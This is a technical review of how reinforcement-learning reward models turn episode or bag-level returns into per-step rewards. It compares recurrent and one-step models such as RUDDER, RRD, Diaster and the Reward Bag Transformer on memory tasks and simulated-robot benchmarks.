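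On a synthetic dataset with planted patterns, their instance scores ranked the planted time points only slightly better than class activation mapping did (0.612 against 0.607, where 1 is perfect). Class activation mapping calculates its scores from the weights of an ordinary embedding-space network after training. So a model trained only to predict bag labels can give instance scores that are nearly as good. However, these were classification tasks, and the networks could use data from both before and after a time point, whereas a reward model that runs alongside an agent has only past data.

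### From unordered bags to episodes

Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars (2019), in *In Defense of LSTMs for Addressing Multiple Instance Learning Problems*, apply an LSTM to unordered bags. They compare it to a person who counts the rotten apples in a basket by taking the apples out one at a time and keeping a tally. The LSTM reads the instances in an arbitrary order, and its final state becomes the vector for the whole bag, which makes this an embedding-space model.

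The LSTM did best when the label depended on several instances together. Its error rate for deciding whether a bag of digits contained both a 3 and a 6 was 3.5%, compared with 27.4% and 28.5% for the attention networks of Ilse and colleagues. For counting the nines in a bag, its error rate was 7.4%, compared with 11.9% for the better attention network. Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars also report that their LSTM could label single instances almost as well as a network trained on instance labels. However, whether a digit is a 9 doesn't depend on the rest of the bag, whereas the reward for standing in the treasure zone depends on whether the agent already has the key.

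Early and colleagues built their reward models from this LSTM rather than from MIL models based on graph networks or transformers, which have no equivalent of a hidden state carried forward in time.

### Four reward models

All four of their models begin with a *feature extractor*, a small network that turns each step into a list of numbers called features, and end with a *head network* that makes the prediction. They differ in what comes between these two networks and in what the head predicts.

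| Model | Input to the head network | Output of the head network | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step network | Features of the current step | Reward for the step | Sum of the rewards |
| Embedding-space LSTM | Hidden state after the last step | Return | The output itself |
| Instance-space LSTM | Hidden state after the current step | Reward for the step | Sum of the rewards |
| CSC instance-space LSTM | Hidden state after the current step, joined to the features of that step | Reward for the step | Sum of the rewards |

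The one-step network is mi-Net with sum pooling. The embedding-space LSTM applies Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars's model to episodes. To get step rewards from it, Early and colleagues feed the hidden state after each step into the trained head and take differences between the outputs, as in RUDDER.

The instance-space LSTM has almost the same layers as the embedding-space LSTM, but its head outputs a reward at every step. Training compares the sum of these rewards with the true return, so the gradient flows back through every predicted reward, unlike in the embedding-space model.

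CSC stands for *concatenated skip connection*, a path that carries the current step's features around the LSTM and joins them to its hidden state. In the experiments on simulated control tasks, the hidden state has only two numbers. The head of the plain instance-space LSTM receives only those two numbers, so they have to describe both the relevant history and the agent's current situation. With the skip connection, the head gets the current situation directly, and the hidden state is free to represent the history. On the largest task, the CSC model's head receives 66 numbers, two from the hidden state and 64 features.

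### The test problems

Early and colleagues first tested the models on three toy problems. Each problem uses bags of 10 to 20 instances. An instance is a pair of numbers, and a bag's label is the sum of its instance rewards.

In Toggle Switch, an instance gives the position of a switch and a value $v$, and the reward is $v$ if the switch is on and 0 otherwise. The instance contains everything the reward depends on, so a one-step model is enough. In Push Switch, the instance records only whether someone pressed the switch at that moment. A press flips a hidden on/off setting, which determines whether the step earns $v$. In Dial, each instance moves a hidden dial $d$ up or down, and the reward is $d \cdot v$.

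The main experiments use five control tasks. Four of them, including the key-and-treasure task, take place in the same square. In these four, each episode lasts 100 steps and the state contains only the agent's position.

| Task | Reward | What the memory has to represent |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | −1 for each step in the treasure zone up to step 50, then +1 for each step there | Elapsed time |
| Moving | +1 for each step in a treasure zone that slides left and right at constant speed | The zone's position, which follows from elapsed time |
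| Key | +1 for each step in the treasure zone once the agent has the key | Whether the agent has the key |
| Charger | The current charge for each step in the treasure zone; each step in the charging zone adds 0.02 to the charge, up to 1 | The charge |
| Lunar Lander | Points for landing on a pad, then for taking off and hovering | Number of steps on the pad so far, up to 50 |

Lunar Lander is a modified version of a standard test problem in which the agent controls a spacecraft's engines. Its episodes last up to 500 steps, and the state has eight numbers, including position, speed and tilt. The agent earns 1 point for each step the craft spends on the pad, up to 50 steps. After that, it earns 1 point for each step off the ground and another for each step inside a zone above the pad. A bonus of up to 0.2 points per step rewards slow, steady flight near the current target.

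Early and colleagues generated the training episodes for the four navigation tasks with random moves. They limited how many episodes could have the same kind of outcome, which gave them a wide spread of returns. Random play rarely produces anything useful in Lunar Lander, so they reused 9,762 episodes from agents that had trained on the true reward. They chose the models' training settings by a little trial and error. Each result on the navigation tasks averages ten training runs. On Lunar Lander, where many runs got stuck, the results cover only the five runs of each model with the lowest reward error.

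### What the models got right

*Return error* is the mean squared error in predicting the returns of episodes the model did not train on. Lower is better, and the figures after ± are standard errors.

| Return error | One-step network | Instance-space LSTM | CSC instance-space LSTM | Embedding-space LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | 130.8 ± 1.530 | 7.313 ± 2.627 | **0.605 ± 0.166** | 3.151 ± 0.662 |
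| Moving | 22.24 ± 0.441 | 11.13 ± 1.169 | **5.307 ± 0.299** | 13.04 ± 0.899 |
| Key | 7.764 ± 0.232 | 0.488 ± 0.062 | 0.391 ± 0.083 | **0.360 ± 0.055** |
| Charger | 7.783 ± 0.214 | 0.628 ± 0.126 | **0.125 ± 0.012** | 0.689 ± 0.124 |
| Lunar Lander | 2.297 ± 0.058 | 1.223 ± 0.431 | 0.501 ± 0.035 | **0.416 ± 0.048** |

*Reward error* is the mean squared error in predicting each step's reward, which none of the models saw in training. The Lunar Lander figures are in units of 0.00001.

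| Reward error | One-step network | Instance-space LSTM | CSC instance-space LSTM | Embedding-space LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | 0.217 ± 0.001 | 0.263 ± 0.038 | **0.073 ± 0.016** | 101.8 ± 60.35 |
| Moving | 0.068 ± 0.000 | 0.069 ± 0.005 | **0.026 ± 0.002** | 3.033 ± 0.715 |
| Key | 0.011 ± 0.000 | 0.002 ± 0.000 | **0.001 ± 0.000** | 0.010 ± 0.008 |
| Charger | 0.025 ± 0.000 | 0.005 ± 0.001 | **0.001 ± 0.000** | 0.037 ± 0.016 |
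| Lunar Lander | 7.484 ± 0.861 | 9.336 ± 3.116 | **7.365 ± 1.032** | 120.2 ± 24.27 |

Memory makes a large difference to the return error in every task. On Timer, the square root of the error is about 11 points per episode for the one-step network and less than 1 point for the CSC model.

Comparing the two plain LSTMs is the fairest test of predicting returns against predicting rewards, because neither has a skip connection. The embedding-space LSTM has the lower return error on Timer, Key and Lunar Lander, and the instance-space LSTM does on Moving and Charger. None of these gaps reaches two standard errors, so on this evidence the two designs are about equally good at predicting returns. The embedding-space LSTM also beats the CSC model on Key and Lunar Lander, but by margins small enough to be chance.

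For rewards, however, the instance-space LSTM has the lower error on all five tasks. The gap is largest on Timer, where the embedding-space LSTM's error of 101.8 means that its predicted rewards are typically off by about 10 points, although the true rewards are all between -1 and 1. The standard error of 60 shows that a few very bad runs account for much of this figure. The gap on Moving, where the embedding-space LSTM's error is 3.033 and the instance-space LSTM's is 0.069, is more consistent across runs.

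The results on Dial are similar:

| Dial | Return error | Reward error |
|---|---|---|
| One-step network | 5.489 | 0.954 |
| Embedding-space LSTM | 0.434 | 0.244 |
| Instance-space LSTM | 0.111 | 0.026 |
| CSC instance-space LSTM | 0.121 | 0.022 |

On Push Switch, the reward error was 0.206 for the embedding-space LSTM and 0.021 for the instance-space LSTM. The embedding-space LSTM predicted returns better there than the one-step network did, but its step rewards were worse.

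### Good totals from bad rewards

Write $e_t$ for the error in the predicted reward at step $t$ of an episode with $T$ steps. The episode's return error is $\big(\sum_t e_t\big)^2$ and its reward error is $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t e_t^2$. The two are related by

$$\Big(\sum_{t} e_t\Big)^2 \;\le\; T^2 \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} e_t^2.$$

If the reward error is zero, the return error must be zero too. The reverse isn't true, because errors on different steps can cancel.

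Nothing in the embedding-space LSTM's training prevents such errors. Its head is trained only on the hidden state at the end of each episode, but the differencing method also uses its predictions from the middle. On Timer, every training episode lasts 100 steps, so if the hidden state tracks time, the head only receives states for step 100 during training. To compute step rewards, it then has to predict from a state for step 40, which is unlike any it was trained on. It might output 70 there and 20 at the next step, giving a reward of −50 for a step worth at most 1 point. The later differences would cancel this error, and the final prediction could still be right. Early and colleagues similarly suggest that the step rewards are probably poor because the model never computes them during training.

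The pattern across tasks fits this account, although none of the experiments tests it directly. The embedding-space LSTM's rewards are very poor on Timer and Moving, where the memory has to track time. On Key, the memory only has to record whether the agent has the key, and a hidden state from the middle of an episode can look much like one from the end. The LSTM's reward error there is about the same as the one-step network's. On Dial, bags vary in length from 10 to 20 instances, so the head learns from hidden states at many different points, and its rewards are inaccurate but not wildly so.

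One remedy is to train the return prediction at every step, as RUDDER does. Early and colleagues did not include such a model, so their results don't show how well return prediction works with that extra training.

Instance-space models can also get an episode's total right while getting its individual steps wrong. Suppose a model's predictions on Timer are 1 point too high at every odd-numbered step and 1 point too low at every even-numbered step. The errors cancel over a 100-step episode, so the training loss is zero, but the reward error is 1. Only a model that can keep track of the step number could make this mistake, and on Timer and Moving the memory is there to keep track of time. Episodes of different lengths would expose the error, because the total would be 1 point too high in an episode of 99 steps.

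This may partly explain why the plain instance-space LSTM had no lower reward error than the one-step network on Timer and Moving, while its error on Key and Charger was about five times smaller. The two-number bottleneck probably contributes too, since the CSC model is equally free to misplace rewards and still did much better.

This kind of error appeared on Lunar Lander, where the true rewards are never negative. The LSTM models predicted negative rewards for some steps and made up for them with rewards that were too high elsewhere. Early and colleagues changed the last layer of the head to discourage negative outputs, which improved the LSTM models but did not remove the problem.

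The difficulty of inferring instance labels from bag labels predates reward modelling. *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* (2011) describes an extreme case in which a bag is positive if any of its instances is positive, and every bag contains both a positive and a negative instance. A model can then label every bag correctly by always predicting positive, without learning anything about the instances. Reward data is more informative because returns vary between episodes, and a model needs that variation to work out the step rewards.

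*LadderMIL* (2025) restates a necessary condition for learning instance labels when a prediction about one instance also uses information from outside it. Roughly, the outside information must not let the model express anything that it couldn't express from the instance alone. A reward model with memory breaks this condition by design, because it needs to represent whether the agent has the key, which can't be determined from the agent's position. The condition assumes that an instance's label depends only on the instance, so breaking it doesn't rule out learning step rewards that depend on history, but it does mean that results about ordinary MIL can't be relied on here.

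### How much a low reward error is worth

The one-step network's reward errors also look better than they are. On Timer, the network cannot distinguish an early step in the treasure zone from a late one. If the agent spends about as many steps there before step 50 as after, the network's best prediction is a reward of about 0 everywhere. Its reward error would then equal the proportion of steps spent in the treasure zone, so 0.217 would mean about 22% of steps. A model that gives the agent no guidance can therefore have a lower error than the plain instance-space LSTM, which scores 0.263 despite having learned much of how the returns work. The CSC model's error of 0.073 is a real improvement over both.

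On Lunar Lander, none of the models predicts the step rewards well. Early and colleagues divided this task's rewards by 100 for training, and the errors are on that scale. Converted back, the typical error per step is about 0.86 points for the CSC model and 0.87 for the one-step network, when no step is worth more than 2.2 points. The two models' errors differ only on the returns, where they are typically about 71 points for the CSC model and 152 for the one-step network. Still, the average reward error doesn't reliably show how useful a model is for training agents. The CSC and plain instance-space LSTMs have similar reward errors on this task, given the uncertainty, but only agents trained with the CSC model reliably learned to hover.

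Reward error also counts any difference from the oracle's rewards as a mistake. RUDDER's reward for taking the key would therefore count as an error, even though an agent could learn faster from it. The embedding-space LSTM's moderate errors on Key and Charger may also come partly from giving credit earlier than the oracle did. Early credit can't explain the error on Timer, which is 10 points per step, about as large as a typical error in the one-step network's prediction for the whole episode.

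## Do one-step reward models suffice when rewards are only delayed?

One-step reward models suffice in principle if the hidden reward for each step depends only on the current state and action. The one-step network failed on Early and colleagues' control tasks because the state left out something the reward depended on. Many delayed-reward benchmarks don't have this problem. Their designers take a task with an ordinary reward at every step, hide those rewards, and show the agent only the total at the end of the episode. The two kinds of task are easy to confuse because in both, each episode is labeled with a single return.

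### Late reports and missing information

A quick test of whether rewards are only delayed or also depend on history is whether the difficulty would disappear if the environment reported every reward immediately. It would for a robot that gets a point for each metre it runs, but not in the key-and-treasure task, where a step in the treasure zone would give 1 point in some episodes and 0 in others, with nothing in the state to explain the difference.

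When only the report is late, a one-step model can recover the rewards by solving equations. Take two invented episodes of ten steps. In the first, a robot runs for 8 steps and stands still for 2, and the return is 8. In the second, it runs for 4 steps and stands still for 6, and the return is 4. If running is worth $r$ per step and standing is worth $s$, then

$$8r + 2s = 8, \qquad 4r + 6s = 4,$$

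and the only solution is $r = 1$, $s = 0$. A real task has many more states, but the principle is the same, and each episode adds an equation. Sometimes several sets of rewards give the right total for every possible episode. They all rank policies in the same order, so any of them has the right best policy.

In the key-and-treasure task, paths A and B give two equations with the same left-hand side but right-hand sides of 10 and 0, so no one-step reward model can satisfy both unless the state includes a "has key" flag. Whether a task needs a reward model with memory therefore depends on what the state records as well as on the reward rule.

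Some rewards occur late, such as a bonus paid on delivery. A one-step model can fit these returns by putting the whole bonus on the last step, but the agent still faces the same delay. Moving the credit to an earlier step, as RUDDER does, helps the agent.

### Spreading the return evenly

The simplest way to turn a return into step rewards is to give every step in an episode equal credit for it, without fitting a model. Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020) do this in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*. The reward for a state-action pair is the average return of the past episodes that contain it, rescaled so that the worst return so far is 0 and the best is 1. Pairs that appear mostly in good episodes get higher rewards. The averages change as the agent improves and collects new episodes.

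In a task with continuous states, the agent almost never visits the same state-action pair twice, so returns can't be averaged over repeated visits. Gangwani and colleagues instead store each step with the rescaled return of its own episode as its reward. The network that estimates Q-values does the averaging, because it gives similar outputs for similar inputs. The method needs no reward network, so it adds little computation and is easy to add to existing algorithms. They compare it with a search method that repeatedly selects the best policies in a population, but leave a proof of convergence to future work.

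Equal credit gives no useful signal on paths A and B, since every pair appears in both. With more varied data, the key zone might get a higher reward because episodes that pass through it tend to score better. But that reward would be the same whether the agent visited the zone before or after the treasure, so it couldn't teach the agent the right order.

### Predicting the return from a sample of steps

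Ren, Guo and colleagues train a one-step reward model to fit the return in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021). They assume the return is approximately a sum of Markovian rewards, and give the distance a robot runs and the number of products made in a period as examples. They acknowledge that without some structure like this, an agent might in the worst case have to try every possible trajectory.

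The direct approach is to minimise the squared difference between the return and the sum of the predicted rewards. For an episode of 1,000 steps, this means running the model on all 1,000 steps to learn from one label. *Randomized return decomposition* (RRD) instead picks $K$ steps at random and scales up their sum. For an episode of $T$ steps with return $G$, the loss is

$$\Big(G - \frac{T}{K}\sum_{t \in I} \hat R(s_t, a_t)\Big)^2,$$

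where $I$ is the random set of $K$ steps. The scaled sum is right on average, but it varies with the choice of steps, and squaring turns this variation into an extra cost. Ren and colleagues show that the average loss equals the full squared error plus

$$T^2 \cdot \text{Var}(\hat R) \cdot \frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{T-K}{T-1},$$

where $\text{Var}(\hat R)$ is the variance of the predicted rewards within the episode. The extra term penalises rewards that differ a lot from step to step. It disappears when $K = T$. When $K = 1$ it is at its largest, and the best solution for episodes of equal length is the uniform method with a different scale.

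The running robot shows how the penalty works. These rewards minimise the average loss on the two episodes above. Their true values are 1 and 0, and the true returns are 8 and 4.

| Steps sampled ($K$) | Reward for running | Reward for standing | Predicted return, first episode | Predicted return, second episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 6.3 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.21 | 7.3 | 4.7 |
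| 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 8.0 | 4.0 |

Every choice of $K$ ranks running above standing, but small samples shrink the gap. With two known states, this only reduces accuracy. A large task, however, has far fewer labels than steps. A million steps of experience contain only 1,000 returns if every episode lasts 1,000 steps, and a flexible network can fit these returns with many sets of rewards that give the agent no useful guidance. The penalty rules out the more erratic sets.

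### Results on simulated robots

The standard test modifies the locomotion tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The agent controls the joints of a simulated body and normally earns a reward at each step, mainly for moving forward. In the *episodic* version, which lasts at most 1,000 steps, it receives zero until the last step and then the sum of the hidden rewards. This tests whether a method can handle delayed rewards, but it doesn't test memory, because the hidden reward is still the simulator's ordinary step reward.

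Three papers use this test with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learns from stored experience.

| Study | Method proposed | Sequence model in the comparison | Runs per method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangwani and colleagues | Uniform credit | Transformer trained to predict the return | 5 | Uniform credit learned fastest on every task |
| Ren and colleagues | RRD | RUDDER's LSTM | 30 | RRD generally beat RUDDER and uniform credit |
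| Lin and colleagues | One-step rewards learned from a GRU | RUDDER's LSTM | 5 | Beat RUDDER on all seven tasks, and uniform credit and RRD on most |

SAC without redistribution learned nothing useful in Gangwani and colleagues' experiments, so the delay itself is a serious obstacle. All three papers plot learning curves but don't tabulate final scores, so they rank the methods but don't quantify the gaps between them. The new method performs best in each paper, and the first two papers share two authors. Gangwani and colleagues also didn't rerun the Transformer but used results supplied by its developers, which were missing for three of the tasks.

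These results don't settle whether memory helps, because RUDDER differs from RRD in more than its LSTM. RUDDER predicts the return and takes differences between successive predictions, while RRD predicts the step rewards directly. Ren and colleagues attribute RUDDER's weaker results to the difficulty of predicting a return far in advance and to its need for fresh data from the current policy, which makes it a poor fit for an algorithm that learns from stored experience. Neither explanation would apply in the same way to an LSTM that outputs step rewards, like Early and colleagues' instance-space models, and none of the three papers includes such a model.

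Ren and colleagues found that the penalty on uneven rewards mattered, since RRD did worse in most tasks when they subtracted an estimate of it. They also tested sample sizes from 1 to 128 steps. Larger samples generally worked better, but going beyond their default of 64 clearly helped only on HalfCheetah, which has the longest episodes.

### A recurrent model that trains a one-step model

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, use memory for part of the process. Their method, Diaster, trains a GRU to score any stretch of an episode. Training cuts the episode at a random step $c$ and asks for the scores of the two pieces to add up to the return:

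$$F(\text{steps before } c) + F(\text{steps from } c \text{ onwards}) \approx G.$$

Splitting a return between two pieces is easier than splitting it among 1,000 steps, and each episode can be cut in many places. The reward for each step is then the change in $F$ when that step is added to the opening stretch, as in RUDDER. This reward depends on the whole episode so far, so a second network learns to predict it from the current state and action alone, and the agent trains on those predictions.

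Lin and colleagues also removed the second network and gave the agent the GRU's differences directly. Performance fell on all four tasks they tried. They say this happened because the agent's reward then depended on history, which makes its learning problem unstable.

Another experiment varied the number of cuts. With no cuts, the GRU only has to predict the whole return. With a cut after every step, the method reduces to a one-step model. Both extremes did badly on the four tasks, and one or five cuts worked best. Lin and colleagues say the one-step model failed because it cannot represent long-term structure. That is hard to reconcile with the benchmark, where the hidden reward is Markovian and a one-step model could represent it exactly. A more likely explanation is the shortage of labels that Ren and colleagues describe. Cutting an episode into a few pieces, like penalising uneven rewards,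 limits the number of wrong solutions that fit the data.

Diaster would struggle with the key-and-treasure task even though it contains a GRU. Call the stretch of the loop that begins at the key zone X, and the stretch that begins at the treasure zone Y. Path A is X followed by Y, and path B is Y followed by X. Cutting each path between its two stretches gives

$$F(X) + F(Y) = 10, \qquad F(Y) + F(X) = 0,$$

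which no function can satisfy. The GRU starts again from an empty memory at the cut, so it can't connect the treasure to a key collected in the earlier piece. The second network would then lose more information, because it gives a treasure step the same reward with or without the key. None of this contradicts Lin and colleagues' theory, which assumes that the return is a sum of rewards for single states and actions.

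### Newer methods

Later work has kept the assumption of Markovian rewards and added more structure to the one-step model. Zhang et al. (2023), in *Interpretable Reward Redistribution in Reinforcement Learning*, learn a graph of which parts of the state and action influence the reward, and train the policy only on the parts that matter. They prove that, under their assumptions, the data determine the hidden Markovian reward, and report better results than earlier methods on the MuJoCo tasks. *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (2025) models the unknown rewards as a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model in which the rewards of similar steps are correlated and uncertainty is tracked. The ordinary squared-error loss is a special case with no correlation between steps and no label noise. The paper also reports gains on several MuJoCo tasks.

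*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) applies the idea to a programme that encourages people to exercise. The system makes 12 decisions a week, and the label is a weekly reward. After each week, the system fits a prediction for every decision so that the 12 predictions add up to that reward. The inputs include estimates of the participant's condition that week, so the designers put some of the relevant history into the state by hand.

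Language models can also provide structure. *Latent Reward* (2024) uses a language model to design several measures of how well a step went, and learns to convert these measures into rewards that account for the return. Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026), in *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, show a language model the finished episode and ask it which earlier events explain the outcome. A fixed rule then moves the reward to those events without changing the total.

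Corcoll and colleagues tested both approaches on Crafter, a game with a tree of technology achievements, and paid the achievement rewards as one sum at the end. Their baseline was PPO with a recurrent policy, which can remember earlier steps but learned from the late reward. It scored close to random play. The method from *Latent Reward* scored higher. Corcoll and colleagues' own method roughly matched it when episodes were limited to 150 steps and scored about twice as high when the limit was 1,000. All three methods used the same policy architecture, so memory in the policy was not enough to overcome the delay. The comparison doesn't include a reward model that learns its own memory from the returns.

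### Watch repair, with a decision and a delay

Selvakumar compares RUDDER's LSTM with an explicit statistical test of cause and effect in a small simulation of the watch-repair problem. The agent sees one of four brands and decides at the first step whether to repair the watch. Its actions in the next 50 steps have no effect. Two counters go up at random and add to the delivery cost, and at the end a repaired watch earns its sale price minus the costs. Based on the published settings, repairing gains about 3.5 points on average for two brands and loses about 1.5 for the other two. The random costs have a standard deviation of about 11 points across episodes, so it is hard to tell the right choice from a single episode.

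The causal test records how often each part of the state changes after each action. A part counts as controlled if it changes at clearly different rates after the two actions. In all 20 runs, only the flag showing whether the watch has been repaired met this criterion. The method then averages the returns for each brand and choice, ignoring the counters. This step is ordinary Monte Carlo learning at a single decision.

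Success meant making the right first decision in 95% of the latest 750 episodes. Over 20 random seeds, the causal test needed 1,532 episodes on average and RUDDER needed 3,327, a difference Selvakumar reports as statistically significant. With the causal test, one seed took 7,757 episodes, and the other 19 took between 1,196 and 1,221, averaging about 1,205. Much of that 1,205 probably comes from the method's fixed rules. Trying each choice at least 60 times for each of four brands takes at least 480 episodes, and the mistakes made during those trials then have to drop out of the 750-episode window.

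This study has a single author and uses an LSTM of only 16 units on a task with one decision that matters. The setting also suits the causal test unusually well, because the state has just five parts and the agent can see all of them. The test was impractical for a language-model agent, so Selvakumar replaced it with a handwritten rule about which actions count.

The study doesn't test memory either. The state records the brand, the counters and whether the watch has been repaired, so the final payment depends only on the final state, apart from random noise. A one-step reward model could predict that payment without a memory of the first decision, but it might assign all the reward to the final step. The result is evidence about two ways of moving credit to an earlier step, but Selvakumar didn't include a one-step reward model in the comparison.

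### Where direct tests are missing

Early and colleagues' five control tasks, all of which need memory, are still the closest direct test of recurrent against one-step reward models. They trained their one-step network with the ordinary squared error on the return. Adding RRD's penalty would not let it fit the returns on the Key task, because no set of one-step rewards can.

Neither Raposo and colleagues' Key-to-Door experiment nor Patil and colleagues' key-and-chest corridor compared a recurrent reward model with a one-step one. The main experiments on uniform credit, RRD and Diaster used locomotion tasks whose hidden rewards don't depend on a remembered event. These experiments leave two comparisons open. One is to test an LSTM that outputs step rewards on episodic MuJoCo. A one-step model can already represent the reward there, so any advantage of the LSTM would have to come from easier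 learning. The other is to test the one-step methods on memory tasks with episodes of 1,000 steps, ten times as long as in Early and colleagues' navigation tasks. The argument from paths A and B implies that these methods would misjudge the rewards, but not how much worse the trained agents would perform.

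## What changes when labels cover segments instead of whole episodes?

Segment labels give a reward model more to learn from than episode labels because fewer steps share each label. The return of a 1,000-step episode gives one equation with 1,000 unknown rewards. If a rater divides the episode into ten equal segments and labels each with its total reward, the model gets ten equations with 100 unknowns each.

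Segment totals also limit how far a model can misplace a reward. A network trained on episode returns could put the whole return on the last step. If it is trained on a total for every 100 steps, it can only shift a reward within that reward's segment.

Segment labels have a drawback for a model with memory, because every segment except the first follows events in the episode that may affect its label.

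### Where the memory starts

Both paths in the key-and-treasure task can be cut into two segments, X and Y. X begins at the key zone, and Y begins at the treasure zone, where the agent spends 10 steps. Path A is X then Y, with labels 0 and 10. Path B is Y then X, and both labels are 0.

Segment Y contains the same steps on both paths, but its label is 10 on one and 0 on the other. A recurrent model that starts every segment with an empty memory has to predict the same value for both, and the best it can do is 5, which is the same mistake the one-step model makes. The recurrent model could have told the paths apart if it had trained on whole episodes.

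The remedy is to run the model over the earlier steps first. For a segment from step $a$ to step $b$, the predicted total is

$$\hat G_{\text{seg}} = \sum_{t=a}^{b} R'(s_t, a_t, h'_{t+1}),$$

where $h'_a$ comes from applying the update rule to steps $0$ to $a-1$. The rewards for those steps don't count towards this label, but the memory reaches segment Y with the key already recorded.

A recurrent reward model that carries its hidden state across segments must process the earlier steps of an episode before it can predict the reward for a later segment. If training goes through each episode in order, one pass over a 1,000-step episode produces predictions for all ten of its 100-step segments. But when training picks segments at random, using a label on the last segment means processing the 900 steps before it. Saving the hidden state at each boundary avoids that computation, but the saved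 states go out of date as the network learns. A dataset of loose clips may not contain the earlier steps at all.

The training signal also has to flow back through the earlier steps. If it stops at the segment boundary, the label on Y can change how the network uses a record of the key, but it can't train the network to make that record. The network would have to learn to make the record from segments that contain both the key and the treasure.

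Starting a segment with an empty memory is sometimes the right choice. A person who labels an isolated clip can't know whether the agent took the key before the clip began, so the label can depend only on what the clip shows. If an oracle instead computes rewards over the full episode and sums them by segment, the labels can depend on earlier steps, so the model needs those steps too.

### Bagged rewards as a decision process

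Tang and colleagues define the general problem as a *bagged reward Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process has a reward for each state-action pair. In the bagged version, a function supplied by the environment splits each trajectory into bags, and each bag has a single reward. The agent's goal is to maximise the expected sum of its bag rewards.

A problem with one reward per bag of steps can be turned into an ordinary one by redistributing each bag's reward over its steps. If the step rewards in every bag add up to the bag's reward, the best policies for the ordinary problem are also the best for the bagged one. The proof applies the argument behind RUDDER's first theorem to each bag, using the fact that the total reward for each trajectory stays the same.

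The theorem assumes that suitable step rewards exist. In an ordinary decision process, these rewards can depend only on the current state and action. If the state doesn't record the key, no such rewards fit both copies of segment Y, so the reduction doesn't apply.

Keeping each bag's total also prevents credit from moving from one bag to another. RUDDER could move much of the reward for the treasure back to when the agent took the key. If the key and the treasure are in different bags, the treasure's points have to stay in the treasure's bag, and the agent still has to learn by itself that the key leads to them.

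### The Reward Bag Transformer

Tang and colleagues' reward model is the Reward Bag Transformer. A Transformer uses attention to compute the output for each step as a weighted average over other steps, and it has no hidden state that passes from step to step.

The model first runs three layers in which each step can draw only on itself and earlier steps. A final layer is *bidirectional*, so a step can also draw on later ones. This layer gives each step $t$ a query vector $q_t$, a key vector $k_t$ and a single number $v_t$, and the reward is

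$$\hat r_t = \sum_{\ell} w_{t\ell}\, v_\ell, \qquad w_{t\ell} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_\ell / \sqrt d)}{\sum_{j} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt d)},$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Unlike the attention weights of Ilse and colleagues, these rewards can be negative and needn't add up to 1.

Training minimises the squared difference between each bag's reward and the sum of its predicted step rewards, plus a penalty for errors in predicting the next state. After each new trajectory, the model updates and recomputes the rewards of the stored experience, and SAC trains the policy with these rewards.

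The bidirectional layer makes sense for labelling stored experience, since the bag is already complete. But the reward for a step can then depend on what happened afterwards, while SAC's policy takes only the current state as input. Arjona-Medina and colleagues avoided such rewards in RUDDER because they found them noisier.

The Transformer also has the problem of where the memory starts, because it reads a window of limited length and can't use anything before it. Tang and colleagues tried several window lengths on one robot, Ant. In the text they recommend 500 steps for training and 100 for recomputing rewards, but the caption of the corresponding figure swaps the two numbers.

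Training pushes the sum of the step rewards towards the bag's total but doesn't guarantee that they match. *EBaReT* (2025), which applies bagged rewards to automated bidding for online advertising, makes the match exact. It takes a score for each step from a separately trained network, turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and multiplies each share by the bag's total. As a result, a step can't get a negative reward in a bag with a positive total.

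### Scores by bag length

Tang and colleagues tested the model on four MuJoCo robots and six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated control problems. Their main labels are simulated sums of the hidden step rewards. They compared six alternatives:

- SAC trained directly on the bag rewards, each paid at the bag's last step
- Gangwani and colleagues' uniform credit
- RRD
- a method that changes the value function to take in sequences
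- two methods designed for sparse rewards

With bags of a fixed length between 5 steps and the whole episode, the Reward Bag Transformer did best throughout, and with short bags it came close to SAC trained on the true step rewards. Those scores appear only as plots. For bags of varying length, Tang and colleagues give average scores over three runs:

| Robot | Bag length | SAC on bag rewards | Uniform credit | RRD | Reward Bag Transformer |
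|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 25–200 | 3 | 269 | 2,662 | 5,360 |
| Ant | 100–500 | −115 | 215 | 2,601 | 4,898 |
| Hopper | 25–200 | 287 | 3,275 | 2,509 | 3,433 |
| Hopper | 100–500 | 360 | 3,016 | 3,090 | 3,448 |
| HalfCheetah | 25–200 | 6 | 10,480 | 10,383 | 11,074 |
| HalfCheetah | 100–500 | −116 | 5,944 | 8,591 | 10,881 |
| Walker2d | 25–200 | 222 | 3,840 | 3,999 | 5,198 |
| Walker2d | 100–500 | 251 | 3,398 | 4,221 | 4,979 |

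The Transformer lost at most 9% of its score when the bags got longer. Uniform credit lost 43% on HalfCheetah, though its three runs there differed widely. RRD also did worse on HalfCheetah, but it improved on Hopper and Walker2d. On Hopper with short bags, uniform credit scored within 5% of the Transformer. A training run took about 1 hour with uniform credit, 21 with RRD and 22 with the Transformer. The Transformer spent most of that time recomputing stored rewards.

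In another test, the bags could overlap or leave gaps. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because a step could count twice or not at all. The Transformer still scored between 3,500 and 11,300 depending on the robot, roughly the same as without overlaps. RRD's score on Walker2d fell from 3,537 to 331 when the overlaps and gaps got larger.

Tang and colleagues also tried three labels that aren't plain sums of step rewards, and report that their model beat the alternatives in most environments. One label squares each step's reward, keeps its sign, and adds up the results. A one-step model could fit this label exactly because it is still a sum of one quantity per step. The other two are harder to fit, since one squares the bag's total and the other gives most weight to the bag's best steps.

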